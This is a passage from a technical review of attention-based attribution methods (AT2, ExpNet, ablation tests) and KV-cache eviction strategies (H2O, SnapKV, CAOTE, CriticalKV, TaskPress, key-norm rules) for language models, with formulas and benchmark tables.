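These correlations are weak, but the two causal measures, resampling and blocking attention, did not agree closely with each other either. Their correlation across pairs of sentences averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, so no measure of a sentence's importance could match both closely. Resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones.

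Removing the receiver heads gave modest evidence that they matter. The intact model solved 64.1% of the test problems. It solved 27.7% after Bogdan and colleagues removed its top 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads, and 37.3% after they instead removed 512 other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to tell apart. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention.

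### Learning how much to trust each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fitted a coefficient to every head instead of looking for one special kind. Their method, AT2, scores each source, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, by its influence on a sentence the model has generated:

$$\tau_j = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_j^{(l,h)}$$

Here $a_j^{(l,h)}$ is the attention that source $j$ receives from the generated sentence in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\theta_{lh}$ is that head's learned coefficient. Setting all the coefficients equal would give plain averaging.

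The training target is the effect of ablation. For each training example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked a random half of the tokens in every layer and head, then recorded the probability $p$ that the model would still generate the same sentence. They did this 32 times per example. With $v_j = 1$ for a token they kept and 0 for one they masked, training chooses the coefficients that maximise

$$\text{corr}\Big(\sum_j v_j\,\tau_j,\;\; \log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\Big)$$

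Training AT2 on 2,000 examples takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the system has to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a separate model of the ablation effects for each text instead takes at least 32 forward passes per text for similar accuracy. At that rate, AT2 requires less total computation, including training, after about 2,000 texts.

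Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They measured how much the log-probability of the generated sentence fell when they removed the five top-ranked sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many ablations of each text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did quite poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

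This suggests that plain averaging fails largely because it treats all heads alike. A coefficient can correct for a head whose vectors are short or whose output later layers ignore, but not for differences between the value vectors of two tokens in the same head.

The comparison favours AT2 in two ways. AT2 is both trained and tested on the effects of ablation, and the gradient baseline uses only the size of the gradient, whereas stronger saliency methods multiply the gradient by the input. A practical test on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant passages and several distractors, gives AT2 separate support. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers more than using rankings from plain averaging or from 32 ablations per question.

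*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It uses the attention a region receives in each head to predict the effect of ablating that region. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives 1,152 numbers per region.

### Learning from human highlights

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a model on attention weights, but to predict which words people would highlight. The method, ExpNet, takes the attention weights between each token and the classification token, in both directions, from all 12 heads of BERT's last layer. A small network turns these 24 numbers into a score for the token.

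People had marked the important words in the hate-speech posts. For film reviews and a grammar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the training texts and human annotators labelled the test texts. The labels don't show how removing a word changes BERT's prediction, so the experiment tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. These are some of the F1 scores for agreement with the human labels:

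| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of the 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

On the grammar task, choosing tokens at random beat every method except ExpNet. This may be partly because the existing methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens in every text of a task, whereas ExpNet could mark as many as passed its threshold. On a measure of ranking quality that doesn't depend on a cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech, so part of ExpNet's advantage comes from deciding how many tokens to mark.

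Mihaila prefers human labels because ablation tests also have problems. But a method trained to imitate human highlights could produce convincing highlights even when the classifier relied on something else, which is the danger Jacovi and Goldberg described.

### Moving attention on purpose

If attention weights measure how much tokens matter, changing the weights should change a model's behaviour in a predictable way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They hypothesised that these tokens relay context across a sentence, so extra attention to them should help. They added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token in all heads, before the softmax.

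At a distance of five tokens, the largest setting raised average attention to function tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. The effects on how well the models used earlier context did not follow the prediction:

- GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement.
- OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero.
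- Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain rather than the attention they receive. Their evidence that the tokens matter comes mainly from OPT-1.3B. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions with line breaks harmed a later prediction more than replacing the same number of content words did.

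The experiment does not fully support the conclusion. Information in a token's vector can reach other positions only through attention. Training has already adjusted the weights to predict text well, so raising scores uniformly might not improve predictions even if the weights matter a great deal. The intervention may also have been weak. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales it, so a rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small unless function tokens already held most of the weight. Dangal and Shakya did not check the shift in attention at the longer distances.

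In another test, the models had to recall one of four similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first among the four in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Average attention falls more steeply with distance in the Llama model, which would predict its worse recall, yet Dangal and Shakya count this result against attention as a predictor. Recall in both models improved with distance while average attention fell, which is better evidence for their view, although the spacing between the facts changed too.

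Attention can also serve as a training signal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and counts every token equally. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, give each token $t$ of an answer $y$ a weight $a_t$, so that the reward behind the training objective becomes, up to a term that cancels between the two answers,

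$$r(y) = \beta\,|y| \sum_t a_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives the token during and before training, $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\beta$ is a constant. To get the weights, Huang and colleagues asked the starting model which of the two answers was better. They took the last layer's attention from its one-token verdict, averaged over heads, and reset the first token of each answer to an average weight to remove the sink. They compared this with other weightings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

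| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.60 | 32.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| DPO, equal weights | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Last-layer attention | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| The same with the sink kept | 61.14 | 57.27 | 6.93 | 51.64 |
| Attention rollout | 54.84 | 54.87 | 6.71 | 48.23 |
| Weights the model stated in words | 57.95 | 57.76 | 6.89 | 61.41 |

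Last-layer attention beat equal weights on three of the four scores. Three of the scores fell slightly when the sink was kept, and rollout did worse on all four. Attention from the first and last layers worked better than attention from the middle layers. The main comparisons don't include random weights with the same spread, which would show whether the gain depends on which tokens get the weight. The model's stated importance scores also did well, although they covered parts of an answer instead of single tokens, and Huang and colleagues could use only about a sixth of the training examples. The results show that attention can be useful in training, but the experiments don't test whether the highly weighted tokens caused the verdict.

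### Why attention and ablation can disagree

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) takes a mathematical approach to comparing attention with post-hoc explanations, which analyse a model after training. One source of disagreement between attention and ablation is easy to see in a classifier with one attention layer, where the final score $F$ is a weighted average of the scores $s_j$ that the words would give alone. If someone masks word $j$, the softmax shares its weight among the other words, and the score falls by

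$$F - F_{\text{without } j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(s_j - F)$$

The drop depends on how far the word's own score lies from the average, which the attention weight doesn't show. In this example, $F$ is 1.4:

| Word | Attention weight | Score alone | Weight × score | Drop when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

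Word 1 has the most attention and, with the weights held fixed, the largest contribution. But masking it raises the score to 2.0, because word 3's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The fraction in the formula also grows quickly for large weights, from 1 at a weight of 0.5 to 19 at 0.95. This may partly explain why attention weights are more useful for predicting the effects of masking than they were in the value-zeroing tests of contribution weights.

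*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rescaling to estimate the effect of removing one step from a language model's reasoning. It treats the result as an approximation because removing a step would also change the keys and values of later steps.

No method has been consistently best in recent comparisons. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradients in seven models and six languages. In French, the model LFM2 scored 73.4% for faithfulness with gradients and 59.6% with attention, while in German a Qwen model scored 80.4% with gradients and 82.7% with attention. For both methods and across languages, the results depended on how the test altered the text. Methods also differed less on long texts, by under 2.1% on full film reviews compared with 11.8% on short excerpts.

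Some tests can favour a method merely because of how its scores are distributed. The "soft" version of the ablation test blanks out part of each token's vector, and a method with generally higher scores leaves more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. It also proposes a method that combines gradients with attention.

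### The limits of ablation as a yardstick

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to address the concern that ablation creates unusual inputs. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model has been trained on inputs altered in that way. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe very small changes, and ordinary ablation fails the second. Training with masked text would help, but not when the goal is to study an existing model.

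*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids gaps in the text by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in the same place. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)\; P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)}$$

Likely replacements count more than unlikely ones, so nonsensical prompts have little influence on the result. The exact sum covers the whole vocabulary, so it takes far more computation than deleting the token once.

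The random ablations that AT2 learns from handle redundant evidence better than leave-one-out does, but the advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose a document states a fact in $n$ places and any one of them is enough. A given copy matters only when all the others are masked, which happens with probability $(1/2)^{n-1}$ if each has an even chance of being masked. Each copy therefore gets half the credit it would get alone when there are two, but only about 0.2% when there are ten.

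The model may also have learned the fact in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences selected by any of the methods it tested had a limited effect, because models can write plausible text without them. A small effect can mean that the sentences were unimportant or that the model had a substitute for them.

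The ranking also depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it give a final answer. Calculations mattered most by this test, whereas plans and expressions of doubt ranked higher under resampling. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. Under resampling, accuracy rose sharply at that sentence. Interrupting the model there did not reveal the improvement, because it had not yet done the calculation.

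For the same reason, attention from the final answer back to the prompt can miss text that mattered earlier. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also traces influence through the text the model generated before the answer. In one set of tests, which replaced prompt sentences from the highest-ranked down, attribution methods did better with these graphs than without them in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

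*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows with GPT-2 small that a natural way of coding a head ablation zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has already mixed the heads together, so it doesn't isolate a head. The paper recommends measuring a continuous quantity, since a model can lose confidence without changing its answer. It also recommends comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, on data that wasn't used to choose them.

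## Choosing which cached tokens to delete

An ablation test measures how a token affected an answer that already exists. Eviction is harder because the text that might depend on the token has not been generated yet, and often the user has not even asked the question. *TaskPress* (Park and Hwang, 2026) illustrates this with a detective story. To say what Lady Eleanor hid, a model needs the sentence in which she slips a bottle of arsenic into her purse, but it needs a different sentence to say whether Doctor Black argued near the library. A cache that keeps only the tokens needed for the first question may therefore lose the ones needed for the second.

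In *KVCompose*, Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing the task in advance helps. They used Ruler, a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding a sentence hidden in a long text, and combined each method's accuracy at many levels of compression into one score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the eviction method SnapKV scored 81.8 when it could take the task into account and 61.4 when it had only the text.

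### Which past queries to count

Most eviction methods assume that tokens which attracted attention in the past will go on attracting it. They differ in which past queries they count. H2O and Scissorhands date from 2023, SnapKV and TOVA from 2024. If the text so far has $n$ tokens, their scores for token $j$ in one head are:

| Method | Score of token $j$ | Queries counted |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | $\sum_{i=j}^{n} \alpha_{ij}$ | All so far |
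| Scissorhands | $\sum_{i=n-w+1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}$ | The latest $w$ |
| SnapKV | Average of $\alpha_{ij}$ over a window, smoothed across neighbouring tokens | The last few in the prompt |
| TOVA | $\alpha_{nj}$ | The latest one |

TOVA deletes the token with the lowest score each time a new token arrives and the cache is full. SnapKV runs once, after the model has processed the prompt, and uses a window of the last queries in the prompt, typically 32. If the prompt ends with a question, the window contains it, which helps the model answer that question but not necessarily later ones. H2O and Scissorhands also reserve part of the cache for the most recent tokens.

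H2O's sum favours early tokens, because they have had more queries from which to collect attention. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, prove this for queries and keys with independent random entries. Each query then gives every token it can attend to the same weight on average. Query $i$ divides a total of 1 among $i$ tokens, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_j] = \sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

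If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, no token matters more than any other. But in a text of 1,000 tokens, summing the attention each token receives gives the first token a score of 7.49, token 500 a score of 0.69 and the last token a score of 0.001. In one LLaMA2 head processing 3,600 tokens, Gu, Jiang and colleagues found that H2O deleted a disproportionate number of the tokens after position 1,500. Counting only the attention from a fixed number of recent queries removes the bias, because every token before those queries then has the same number of terms in its sum.

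Their tests on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts that include question answering, summarisation and code, favour the window. These are average scores with a cache of 1,000 tokens (720 for LLaMA2):

| Model | Full cache | H2O | TOVA | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.94 | 38.93 | 40.18 | 40.99 |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.47 | 36.24 | 37.99 | 41.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 27.28 | 24.51 | 24.66 | 26.39 |
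| Gemma-7B | 33.25 | 31.09 | 30.80 | 32.39 |

SnapKV did best with all four models. Part of its advantage could come from smoothing, which helps keep neighbouring tokens together, rather than from the choice of queries.

Using a short window also takes less computation. H2O needs the attention weights of every query, but FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, doesn't return them. A method with a short window can recompute the weights for just the few queries in that window.

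### What deletion does to a head's output

Attention weights are a poor measure of a token's output share, as the three-token example shows. They are a better guide to deletion, which also multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-\alpha_j)$. Leaving out the index of the query, the head's output becomes

$$o^{(-j)} = \frac{o - \alpha_j \tilde{v}_j}{1-\alpha_j}$$

Subtracting the original output gives the exact change, which has the same form as the effect of masking a word in a classifier with one attention layer:

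$$o^{(-j)} - o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - \tilde{v}_j)$$

The size of the change is therefore a factor that depends only on the weight, multiplied by the distance between the token's projected value vector and the output. In the three-token example, the output is (0.19, 0.30):

| Token | Attention weight | Factor | Distance from output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
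| B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.71 | 0.30 |

The order is A, B, C, the same as by attention weight. Value-weighted attention gives B, C, A, and contribution weights give C, B, A. If the cache had room for only one token, choosing it by attention weight would keep A and move the output by 0.57. Choosing it by value-weighted attention would keep B and move the output by 1.83, and choosing it by contribution weight would keep C and move the output by 2.71.

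Zeroing A's value vector would move the output by only 0.21, because A's key would keep its share of the weight. Deleting A also removes its key, so the weights of B and C more than triple and the output's length grows from 0.36 to 1.67.

The difference is greatest for attention sinks. If a sink has nearly all of a head's weight and a value vector of zero, its value-weighted attention is zero, but deleting it makes the head's output vector many times longer.

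Value-weighted attention can be nearly right for an ordinary token in the same head. The token's attention weight is small, so the factor is close to $\alpha_j$. The sink keeps the head's output short, so the distance from the output to the token's vector is close to that vector's length. The product is roughly $\alpha_j\|\tilde{v}_j\|$. A method that scales attention by value norms may therefore rank ordinary tokens well but be seriously wrong about the sink.

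Attention weights don't always rank tokens correctly for deletion either. Deleting a token whose projected value vector equals the head's output leaves that output unchanged, whatever the token's weight, because the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors is already the same.

### Methods that minimise the output error

In *CAOTE*, Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) use the length of this change as an eviction score and delete the tokens with the lowest scores. They compute it from raw value vectors, without the output matrix. The method can also improve other scores. To combine it with H2O, for example, they rescale H2O's sums to add up to 1 and use them in the formula in place of the attention weights.

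The formula is exact for one deletion and one query. With H2O's sums, the formula describes an imaginary query that attends to each token in proportion to the total attention that token has received. In the experiments, the system also deleted 128 tokens at a time while processing the prompt, and the effects of deletions made together can reinforce or offset each other.

On LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.20 with its full cache. With smaller caches, adding CAOTE had these effects:

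| Cache size and method | Original score | With CAOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens, H2O | 16.89 | 33.31 |
| 2,048 tokens, SnapKV | 39.60 | 40.05 |
| 4,096 tokens, H2O | 26.37 | 40.42 |
| 4,096 tokens, TOVA | 41.49 | 42.24 |
| 4,096 tokens, SnapKV | 45.18 | 45.34 |

The gain is very large for H2O and small for the others. H2O did far better in the tests by Gu, Jiang and colleagues, where a cache of 1,000 tokens lowered the older LLaMA3-8B's score by only 3 points, so part of CAOTE's gain may come from an unusually weak baseline. A faster version of CAOTE replaces the head's output in the formula with the plain average of the value vectors. With SnapKV and 2,048 tokens, it scored 40.73, slightly more than the exact version, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on computing the output error precisely.

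Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, consider the whole set of tokens to keep. Let $K$ be that set, $\sigma$ the total attention weight of its tokens and $o_K$ the head's output after everything else is gone. They prove that

$$\|o - o_K\| \;\le\; \sum_{j}\alpha_j\|\tilde{v}_j\| \;-\; \Big(2 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)\sum_{j \in K}\alpha_j\|\tilde{v}_j\|$$

with all lengths in the L1 norm. The first sum covers every token in the cache and doesn't depend on the choice. The bracket is positive only if the kept tokens hold more than half of the attention weight. In that case, keeping tokens with high value-weighted attention lowers the limit on the error. If they hold less than half, the bracket is negative and the same tokens raise it.

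Feng and colleagues therefore fill the first half of the cache with the tokens that have the highest attention weights. These tokens hold more than half of the attention weight in over 99% of heads. They fill the second half with the remaining tokens that have the highest value-weighted attention. In the three-token example with room for two tokens, the first stage keeps A and the second keeps B, which is the best pair. Value-weighted attention alone would keep B and C, the worst pair.

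They added this selection to SnapKV and to two methods that give some heads more of the cache than others, AdaKV and HeadKV. The system compressed each text before receiving the question. On Ruler, with 40% of the cache left, SnapKV's score with Llama-3.1-8B rose from 67.93 to 76.89, compared with 91.05 for the full cache. Across three models and three methods, the gains ranged from 8 to 34 points. On LongBench, the two-stage selection did better in 88 of 90 comparisons, excluding the code tasks, where deleting tokens did little harm anyway. It also reduced the average output error in 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads when the model generated its first token.

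### Do value norms improve eviction?

Simpler methods multiply attention by the value norm from the start. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe call their version VATP and define it as

$$I_j = S_j\,\|v_j\|_1$$

where $S_j$ is the score from H2O or Scissorhands and $v_j$ is the raw value vector. They tested it with LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5-7B on 16 LongBench tasks, keeping half of the cache. VATP beat H2O on 12 of the 16 tasks with each model. It beat Scissorhands on 13 tasks with LLaMA2 and 14 with Vicuna. The average gain over all the tasks was between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

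Because sinks have very short value vectors, VATP always keeps the first 20 tokens with LLaMA2 and the first 40 with Vicuna. The versions of H2O and Scissorhands it is compared with have no such rule, so the comparison changes both the scoring method and the rule. These baselines probably kept the sinks too, since sinks receive so much attention. But the rule also keeps the tokens just after the first one, which may include task instructions.

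Akulov and colleagues got a less favourable result. They found that value norms varied by a factor of up to about 100, which should make the norms important. But multiplying attention by the value norm gave modest gains in some tests with Qwen models and made Llama-3.1-8B perform clearly worse. Using projected instead of raw value vectors didn't change this conclusion. Their final method, KVCompose, uses attention alone and has no rule for keeping the first tokens.

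Several other papers compare scores with and without value information. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, deleted 60% of the cache using H2O's sums, with or without the L1 norm. Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues (2026), in *SELKV*, multiplied the attention from the last 32 queries by the L2 norm, and Park and Hwang used the largest absolute entry of the value vector. The results include:

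| Source | Test | Attention only | With value information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghanighobadi and Fischer | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 47 | 46 |
| Dehghanighobadi and Fischer | Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | 54 | 58 |
| Dehghanighobadi and Fischer | Gemma-7B, HotpotQA | 12 | 13 |
| Dehghanighobadi and Fischer | Gemma-7B, Qasper | 6 | 6 |
| Bouyahiaoui and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench, 25% kept | 39.79 | 39.69 |
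| Park and Hwang | Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper, 50% kept | 41.08 | 42.12 |
| Park and Hwang | Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper, 25% kept | 33.66 | 32.29 |
| Park and Hwang | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiFieldQA, 50% kept | 52.49 | 54.78 |
| Park and Hwang | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiFieldQA, 25% kept | 42.93 | 45.76 |
| Gu, Jiang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, five LongBench tasks | 49.13 | 50.59 |

Most of the differences are small. *DepthKV*'s Qasper test had only 100 questions, so a gain of 4 points means four more correct answers. In *SELKV*, the attention-only score comes from SnapKV, which also combines heads differently, so the difference in results may not come entirely from the measure of importance. Llama-3.1-8B improved in some tests and not in others, so the model alone can't explain why KVCompose did worse with value norms.

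The difference may lie in whether a method protects the sinks. The results of Feng and colleagues fit this explanation well. Their first stage and the methods they compare it with all keep the tokens with the highest attention, which include the sinks. The value norm then affects only the choice among the remaining tokens, and it helps a great deal, including with Llama-3.1-8B. VATP has a rule that protects the first tokens. Gu, Jiang and colleagues have no such rule, but they average the squared value norms of neighbouring tokens, so the sink's short value vector lowers its score much less.

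How a method combines attention from different queries may also matter. Suppose a sink in a text of 4,000 tokens receives 70% of the attention on average, and its value vector is a tenth as long as the others. If the other value vectors have a norm of 1, the sink's average score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The other tokens share the remaining 30% of the attention, so their scores average less than 0.0001. A method that sums or averages over queries would therefore keep the sink even after scaling by value norms.

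KVCompose instead scores a token by the largest weight it receives from any query. The sink's score then can't exceed 0.1, and every token that receives a weight above 0.1 from just one query may rank higher. A long text could contain enough such tokens that the sink gets deleted. This would explain the poor result with Llama-3.1-8B, but Akulov and colleagues didn't report whether the sinks stayed in the cache. It also wouldn't explain why Qwen models were not affected in the same way.

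Another possible explanation doesn't involve sinks. KVCompose sets how many tokens each layer keeps by ranking the scores from all layers together. Attention weights have the same scale in every layer, but value norms don't. Multiplying attention weights by value norms can therefore give more of the cache to layers with long value vectors, whether or not those layers need it.

In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer gave more memory to the layers that a separate measurement identified as sensitive. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 47% to 67% with the same total memory. Adding value norms to the score had changed accuracy by only 1 point.

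So protecting sinks is plausibly part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. A decisive test would keep the same sinks and the same number of tokens per layer in every condition, and vary only whether value norms are used.

### Redundant tokens

Scores for single tokens overlook duplicates. Suppose two tokens have identical keys and values, so that each receives a weight of 0.3. Any score based on attention and values treats them alike, and a method that keeps one will usually keep the other. But one copy can do much of the work of both. The deletion formula also applies to a group of tokens, with $W$ for their total weight and $\bar{v}$ for their average projected value vector, weighted by attention:

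$$\|o^{(-\text{group})} - o\| = \frac{W}{1-W}\,\|o - \bar{v}\|$$

Deleting one copy gives a factor of 0.43 and deleting both gives 1.5, so deleting the second copy adds about two and a half times as much change as deleting the first. A sensible method would delete one copy and use the space for something else.

R-KV is an eviction method for reasoning models, whose long chains of steps often repeat themselves. It lowers a token's score when the token's key closely resembles other keys in the cache, so a token ranks highly only if it receives a lot of attention and its key differs from the others.

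Merging adds a deleted token's value to the value of a token that stays. Bouyahiaoui and colleagues do this in proportion to the cosine similarity of the two value vectors, and drop the token entirely if the cosine is zero or negative. They also add a constant to the merged entry's attention score, because the entry stands for several tokens but would otherwise receive the attention of one. In the example of two identical tokens, adding $\log 2$ to the score of the remaining copy would restore the original output exactly.

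With Llama-3.1-8B and a quarter of the cache, deleting tokens without merging gave a LongBench average of 39.69. Merging every token reduced it to 39.01. Taking similarity into account raised it to 39.57, and the attention correction raised it further to 39.81. Careless merging can evidently do more harm than deletion, and even the best merging method scored only about 0.1 points higher than deletion in this test.

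### Standing in for future queries

All of these scores still need queries to compute the attention weights. If the queries in the prompt are a poor guide to later queries, a system can generate better ones. KVzip has the model reconstruct the text from its cache and ranks the cached entries by how much they contribute to the reconstruction. The reasoning is that if the model can reproduce a text from a cache, it should also be able to answer most questions about the text from that cache. The drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to process the text again, which doubles the length of the prompt.

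TaskPress uses a short description of the task instead. For the detective story, it might be an instruction to track physical evidence, suspicious behaviour and alibis. Park and Hwang append the description to the text and add up the attention each token of the text receives from the description. They multiply this sum by the largest entry of the token's value vector to get its score. They then delete the low-scoring tokens and discard the description. With a text of about 65,000 tokens, a 64-token description increased the time to the first word of the answer by 1.2%. Scoring and deleting tokens took about one eightieth as long as with KVzip.

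Expected Attention avoids extra text altogether by estimating the distribution of future queries. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on Ruler texts of 16,000 tokens. The last two rows show one of the 13 tasks, in which the text is full of items that resemble the one the question asks for:

| Test | Full cache | SnapKV | KVzip | TaskPress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 50% deleted | 93.5 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
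| All tasks, 75% deleted | 93.5 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 68.4 |
| Similar items, 50% deleted | 100 | 43.8 | 99.8 | 50.0 |
| Similar items, 75% deleted | 100 | 17.8 | 82.4 | 10.6 |

KVzip did far better on the similar items because the model has to reproduce every one of them. The task description fits all the items equally well, so its attention is spread across them and each gets too little to stay in the cache. Park and Hwang think such dense texts are rare in practice. On LongBench, where the tasks are closer to ordinary use, TaskPress averaged 43.08 with 75% of the cache deleted, against 39.37 for SnapKV and 38.24 for KVzip.

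The two methods make different assumptions about the distribution $\nu$ of future queries that Haverbeck and colleagues use to define a token's usefulness. KVzip is designed for questions about any part of the text, and TaskPress for questions of one kind. If the questions are of another kind, TaskPress loses some of its advantage. With 75% of the cache deleted, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.11 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, when TaskPress used the right description. It scored between 27.86 and 28.31 with descriptions written for four other question-answering datasets.

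## Key norms and other scores that avoid computing attention

KVzip and TaskPress run extra text through the model as a substitute for the unknown future queries. They still have to compute attention weights, which FlashAttention doesn't return. Several other methods rank tokens without attention weights, mostly from the keys already in the cache.

Limited memory is another reason to avoid attention-based scores. A device with little memory can't hold the cache for a whole prompt, so it processes the prompt in blocks and deletes tokens from the cache after each block. Park, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *KeyDiff*, point out that the device can then compute an attention-based score only from the queries in the blocks processed so far, so it may delete a token that a later block needs.

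### The key-norm rule

The simplest of these scores is the length of the key. Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, found that tokens with short keys tend to receive large attention weights. In Llama-2-7B, the start token and full stops had much shorter keys than other tokens and attracted much more attention. To compress the cache, they keep the tokens with the shortest keys.

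This is surprising, because the score that goes into the softmax is proportional to the key's length:

$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos(q,k)$$

A long key attracts more weight than a short one only if their cosine with the query is positive. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) omits this condition when it states the usual intuition that a long key attracts more weight from any query not at right angles to it. Suppose a query has length 4, two keys have lengths 2 and 6, and $\sqrt{d}$ is 4. If both keys have a cosine of 0.5 with the query, their scores are 1 and 3, and the long key gets 7.4 times as much weight. If the cosine is −0.5, the scores are −1 and −3, and the short key gets 7.4 times as much.

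Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-Filters* that the queries in each head of Llama-3.1-8B they tested tend to point in one shared direction. In the vast majority of heads, the keys tend to point in the opposite direction along the same axis. A typical key in these heads therefore has a negative score with a typical query, and a shorter key brings that score closer to zero.

If this explanation is right, the rule should fail in the few heads where keys and queries point in similar directions. *TriAttention* (2026) does describe keys that receive little attention because their norms are small, in heads that otherwise attend more to distant tokens.

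The rule also keeps attention sinks, but short keys aren't what make them sinks. The first token's key attracts attention because of its direction, as Gu and colleagues found, so a longer key in the same direction would attract even more.

Devoto, Zhao and colleagues proposed another explanation. The short keys they examined had a few large entries and were close to zero elsewhere. Setting the large entries to zero changed the attention maps considerably, while zeroing random entries did not. This shows that a few entries direct attention to the sink, but it doesn't explain why ordinary tokens with short keys also receive attention. They acknowledge having no full theoretical explanation.

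### How well key length works

To measure how closely key length tracks attention, Devoto, Zhao and colleagues deleted the $m$ tokens with the longest keys and added up the attention weight lost. They subtracted the smallest loss possible with $m$ deletions, then summed the difference over every $m$:

$$\text{ALR} = \sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(\text{loss}_m^{\text{key norm}} - \text{loss}_m^{\text{ideal}}\big)$$

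The result is zero if the rule deletes tokens exactly in order of attention. It was low in most heads of Llama-2-7B, but relatively high in the first two layers and in some layers around the twelfth. The method therefore leaves the first two layers uncompressed by default.

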